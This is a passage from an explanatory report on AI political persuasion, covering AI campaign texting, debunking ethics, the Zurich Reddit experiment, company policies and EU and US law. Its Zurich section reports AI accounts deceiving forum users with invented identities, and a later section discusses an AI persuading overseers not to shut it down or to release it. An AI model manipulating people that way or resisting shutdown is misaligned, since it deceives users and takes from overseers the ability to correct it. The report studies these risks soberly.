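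Eight weeks is also short, since people may use the same assistant for years. Small effects might accumulate, or they might fade between conversations as the effects of single conversations do. Even a one-point shift in views on a policy question could matter if a company produced it across hundreds of millions of users, although that is not the same as a one-point shift in votes.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

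Campaigns have tried to get around the exposure problem by contacting voters first. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that a growing number of campaigns used AI agents to text voters in the 2026 American midterm elections. Staff gave the agents approved material, and the agents asked voters what they cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds.

Few people replied. A partner at the texting company Vector Political said in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) that about 5–10% of people respond, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, between one person in 200 and one in 50 has a conversation anything like those in the experiments. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), citing CBS News, reports a response rate of only 1.7% for another campaign. A group told Wisconsin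 Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million people in a Wisconsin court election earlier in the year and received over 10,000 responses, or about 1%. These numbers all come from campaigns or the companies that sell to them, which have little reason to understate the response.

Tadepalli argues that the election results are evidence that AI persuasion was ineffective. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. He reasons that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

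The response rates are better evidence than the election results. Most of that money bought advertisements rather than conversations, so the results are weak evidence of what chatbots can do. Polls are wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. An effect of the likely size would also be too small to detect. If 2% of voters replied to a chatbot and each moved by ten points, average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.2 points, a twentieth of the polling error.

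To find out whether the texts persuaded anyone, a campaign would have to leave a random group of voters off its list and compare them with everyone it tried to reach, including the people who never replied. Ballots are secret, so the campaign would need to survey both groups afterwards or randomize whole precincts and compare their vote counts.

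## The arguments over permission, and the rules in force

### The case for debunking

People who want chatbots to debunk false beliefs can point out that participants in the experiments agreed to the conversation, that the chatbot gave them reasons they could inspect and reject, and that most ended up with a more accurate belief. A doctor does much the same when she explains why a patient's fear of a vaccine is unfounded, and few people think she should keep quiet out of respect for the patient's autonomy.

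Consent is harder to establish outside a study. Someone who asks a chatbot whether NASA faked the Moon landings has invited an answer, though perhaps not three rounds of argument, while someone who asks about camera lenses has not raised the subject. Consent therefore supports correcting people who ask, but gives much less support to a chatbot that looks for false beliefs to correct.

The main objection is that whoever runs the chatbot decides what counts as false. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, when American intelligence agencies were investigating whether the virus had come from a laboratory. A debunking chatbot built that spring might have persuaded millions of people to reject a possibility that was still unresolved. Operators can also abuse this power or lose control of the chatbot. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon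 Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions.

This objection applies to every chatbot that answers factual questions. A company that told its chatbot never to contradict a conspiracy theory would also be deciding on its users' behalf what is true. The objection is more useful as a guide to debunking, which should happen only where the evidence is strong, with sources users can open, and under instructions outsiders can read and test. Outside testing matters because listeners in the experiments were poor judges of accuracy, and reasons that are open to inspection protect people only if somebody checks them.

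### The democratic case for limits

Fung and Lessig (2023), in *How AI could take over elections*, imagine a machine called Clogger whose only goal is to get its candidate elected. It writes a different message for each voter, whether or not it is true, and learns from the responses. They argue that a candidate who won this way would have won because of the better machine, and that voters would not really have chosen the candidate's policies. Hackenburg and colleagues' method of choosing the most persuasive reply applies the same idea on a small scale. The companies that run popular assistants could have more influence than any campaign, because their users come to them.

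Democracy also depends on citizens arguing with one another. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that political decisions get their legitimacy partly from a public exchange of reasons. Opponents can answer a television advertisement because it makes the same claim to everyone, but a chatbot can privately give each voter a different argument that opponents never hear. Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, add that groups of AI-run accounts could fake public agreement. Pennycook and Rand, who helped develop AI debunking, co-wrote the paper.

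Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, argues that citizens lose some control over how they form their beliefs when they cannot tell how a system selected what they are reading. The large number of claims in the persuasion experiments adds to the problem, because people cannot check them all.

One reply is that rival persuaders will cancel each other out, as opposing campaigns already do to some extent. This happens only if the same people hear both sides and the sides have similar resources. Two equally persuasive chatbots could also leave the average vote unchanged while giving both groups of voters false information.

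The second reply is that few people will have these conversations, as Kalla's field experiment and the response rates to campaign texts suggest. This reply is less reassuring about assistants that people already consult about elections.

A third possibility is to teach people about AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this directly with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a short warning that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. All participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their political views, on housing in the first experiment and on one of fifteen other issues in the second.

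The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 59%). The general warning's effect was 1.8 points in the housing experiment and 3.2 points in the other, where the confidence interval just included zero. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue worked no better than the general warning. Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly.

This is encouraging for such a simple measure, but participants read the warning just before the conversation, and users who saw it every day might stop noticing it. Orchinik and Rand also did not test whether the warning makes people resist accurate corrections of factual beliefs. An ideal warning would make people more resistant to bad arguments than to good ones, and nobody has yet shown that this one does.

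### An AI that mediates

A chatbot can take part in political discussion without advocating a position. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to raise the minimum wage. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings, much as in a ranked-ballot election, and shows the group the leading statements. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

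More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the research. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and views within groups were closer afterwards. Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority view.

The chief objection is that the participants never talk to each other. Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, pointed out that they get no chance to explain their feelings and so develop empathy for people who disagree. A statement everyone can sign is useful to a committee that needs a decision, but it is a poor substitute for deliberation if the aim is for citizens to understand one another. The design also does not check facts, so a group that shares a false belief can agree on a false statement. Still, it avoids the main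 problem with a campaign chatbot, which is that the operator chooses the conclusion in advance.

### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview. Members of this Reddit forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, then award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, they claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a separate AI model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

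The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers also falsely told the model that users had given informed consent, and they told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong", the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. A draft had reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

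The forum's members had agreed to have their views challenged by other people, but this did not mean they had consented to every kind of persuader. The invented identities also served as evidence. Learning that a survivor of abuse holds some view about abuse gives readers a reason to take it seriously, and here that reason was fake, even if the argument itself was sound. Members also have grounds to doubt moving stories they later read on the forum, including those written by real survivors.

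### Could an AI talk people out of controlling it?

Some safety researchers worry that an advanced AI with goals of its own could persuade its developers not to shut it down or retrain it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation among the abilities such a system could use to escape control. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played the part of a confined AI in text chats with people who were determined not to release it. He reported persuading some of them and failing with others, but he never published the transcripts, so his results are weak evidence.

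In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient and arranged for a lawyer to speak to it. LaMDA did not have to plan anything for this to happen. Average shifts of a few points on policy questions are a poor measure of the danger that an AI could persuade someone to help it escape, because it might need to persuade only one person with the right access, and might have months to do it. Requiring several people to approve important decisions would reduce the risk, but less so if they all talked to the same system.

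Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Two months later, OpenAI made persuasion one of four tracked risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The highest risk level was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

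OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Mowshowitz was unconvinced, arguing that the need for a wider social response does not excuse the company from tracking the risk itself.

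The experiments show that persuasion meets the "measurable" criterion. Whether it meets the "irreversible" one is more doubtful, because corrections work and most effects on political opinion fade, although nobody can rerun an election. Altman's prediction has come partly true, since AI beat champion debaters in text, but only when it could write far more than they did. No experiment found that AI was close to being able to convince almost anyone of anything.

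OpenAI has since announced another rewrite of the framework for cybersecurity reasons, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework and linked to the April 2025 version, so persuasion remained outside the framework.

OpenAI does address manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks, but sets risk tiers only for the other three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, because the harm depends heavily on who uses a model and how many people they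 reach. But monitoring users would not reveal a slant that the company itself had introduced. The loss-of-control tiers cover deception and evading oversight, yet none describes a model that openly persuades its overseers to free it. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

### What the companies allow

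OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all aim for balance on contested political questions, but their rules on campaigns differ. The table draws on OpenAI's 2026 policies, Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy and January 2026 constitution for Claude, and Google's December 2024 prohibited-use policy and guidelines for its Gemini app.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested political questions | Objective by default, without hiding facts or views to nudge users | Balanced information, and generally no unrequested opinions on divisive issues | Several viewpoints, unless the user asks for one |
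| Campaign use | No mass messaging, voter targeting or public campaign chatbots | No deception and no voter or campaign targeting, but other political writing allowed | No misleading claims about democratic processes made to deceive, but no general ban on campaigning |
| False beliefs | Offer relevant facts and leave the decision to the user | State clear evidence plainly, even if it is unwelcome | Explain that the claim is false, and describe why some people believe it |

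OpenAI has the strictest campaign rules. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit manipulation, deceit, political campaigning and lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use OpenAI's models to help draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to send personalized texts to voters, even if staff review every message first. The texting agents of the 2026 midterms would break this rule if they ran on OpenAI's models, but a campaign can run an open model that no company supervises.

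The definition also does not clearly cover a public chatbot that argues for a higher minimum wage when no ballot measure is pending. Yet OpenAI's ban could cover a chatbot that corrects false claims about a candidate, because it includes implied advocacy and an accurate correction may help one side.

In 2025, Anthropic narrowed its broad ban on campaign and lobbying content after users complained that it prevented legitimate policy research and political writing. Anthropic also instructs Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning, which resembles the bypassing test of manipulation. Claude is also told to treat influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which resembles the hiddenness test.

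OpenAI has changed its position on how its models should respond to false beliefs. In May 2024, its first Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, included a rule against trying to change anyone's mind. In one example, the model states the scientific consensus once, and when the user insists that the Earth is flat, it replies that it is "not here to persuade you". OpenAI later replaced the rule with a principle of seeking the truth together with the user. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) applies that principle to political conversations and states that ChatGPT should not manipulate users or conceal relevant facts to steer them.

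The principle of intellectual freedom in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also weighs against refusing political subjects altogether, because avoiding a topic at scale could shut some viewpoints out of public life. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that the company had reorganized the Spec around five values. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the absolute prohibitions, which include large-scale manipulation, did not change. He quotes a passage in which OpenAI tells the model to raise information that users might have overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as their decision. A chatbot that follows this would offer the man in the opening example the evidence against his theory and let him make up his mind.

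Chatbots do not always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against these rules, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average, but lower on avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 is now old, and the companies have since revised their rules, so a new test would be useful.

### What the law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) has several elements, and a regulator has to establish all of them. A good test is the case of the woman from the start of this report, whose chatbot secretly favoured one candidate's tax plan.

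First, someone must market, supply or use an AI system that employs subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. Her chatbot probably meets this condition, because it posed as a neutral guide while following instructions to campaign. A chatbot that was openly labelled as an advocate and argued honestly probably would not. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban does not cover lawful persuasion.

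Second, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. Because either is enough, a company could not escape the rule simply by denying intent. Hiding one candidate's best arguments might well impair a voter's ability to make an informed decision.

The technique must also cause a decision that the person would not otherwise have made. Voting for a candidate is a decision, but leaning towards one is not yet. Proving causation would be difficult, since an experiment can show that a chatbot changed the average vote without identifying whose vote it changed.

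Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to that person, someone else or a group. An ordinary change of opinion would almost certainly not qualify. The Act's explanatory text emphasizes serious effects on health and finances, so a chatbot that deceived a patient into abandoning cancer treatment would be a much clearer case. A regulator could argue that secretly swinging an election harms a whole population, but the article does not mention elections and the argument would be new.

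Other parts of the Act fit political persuasion better. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also classes systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, so they are allowed but subject to duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. Those duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

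American law relies more on disclosure. California prohibits using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to influence their vote. But the First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including many false statements, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's own words.
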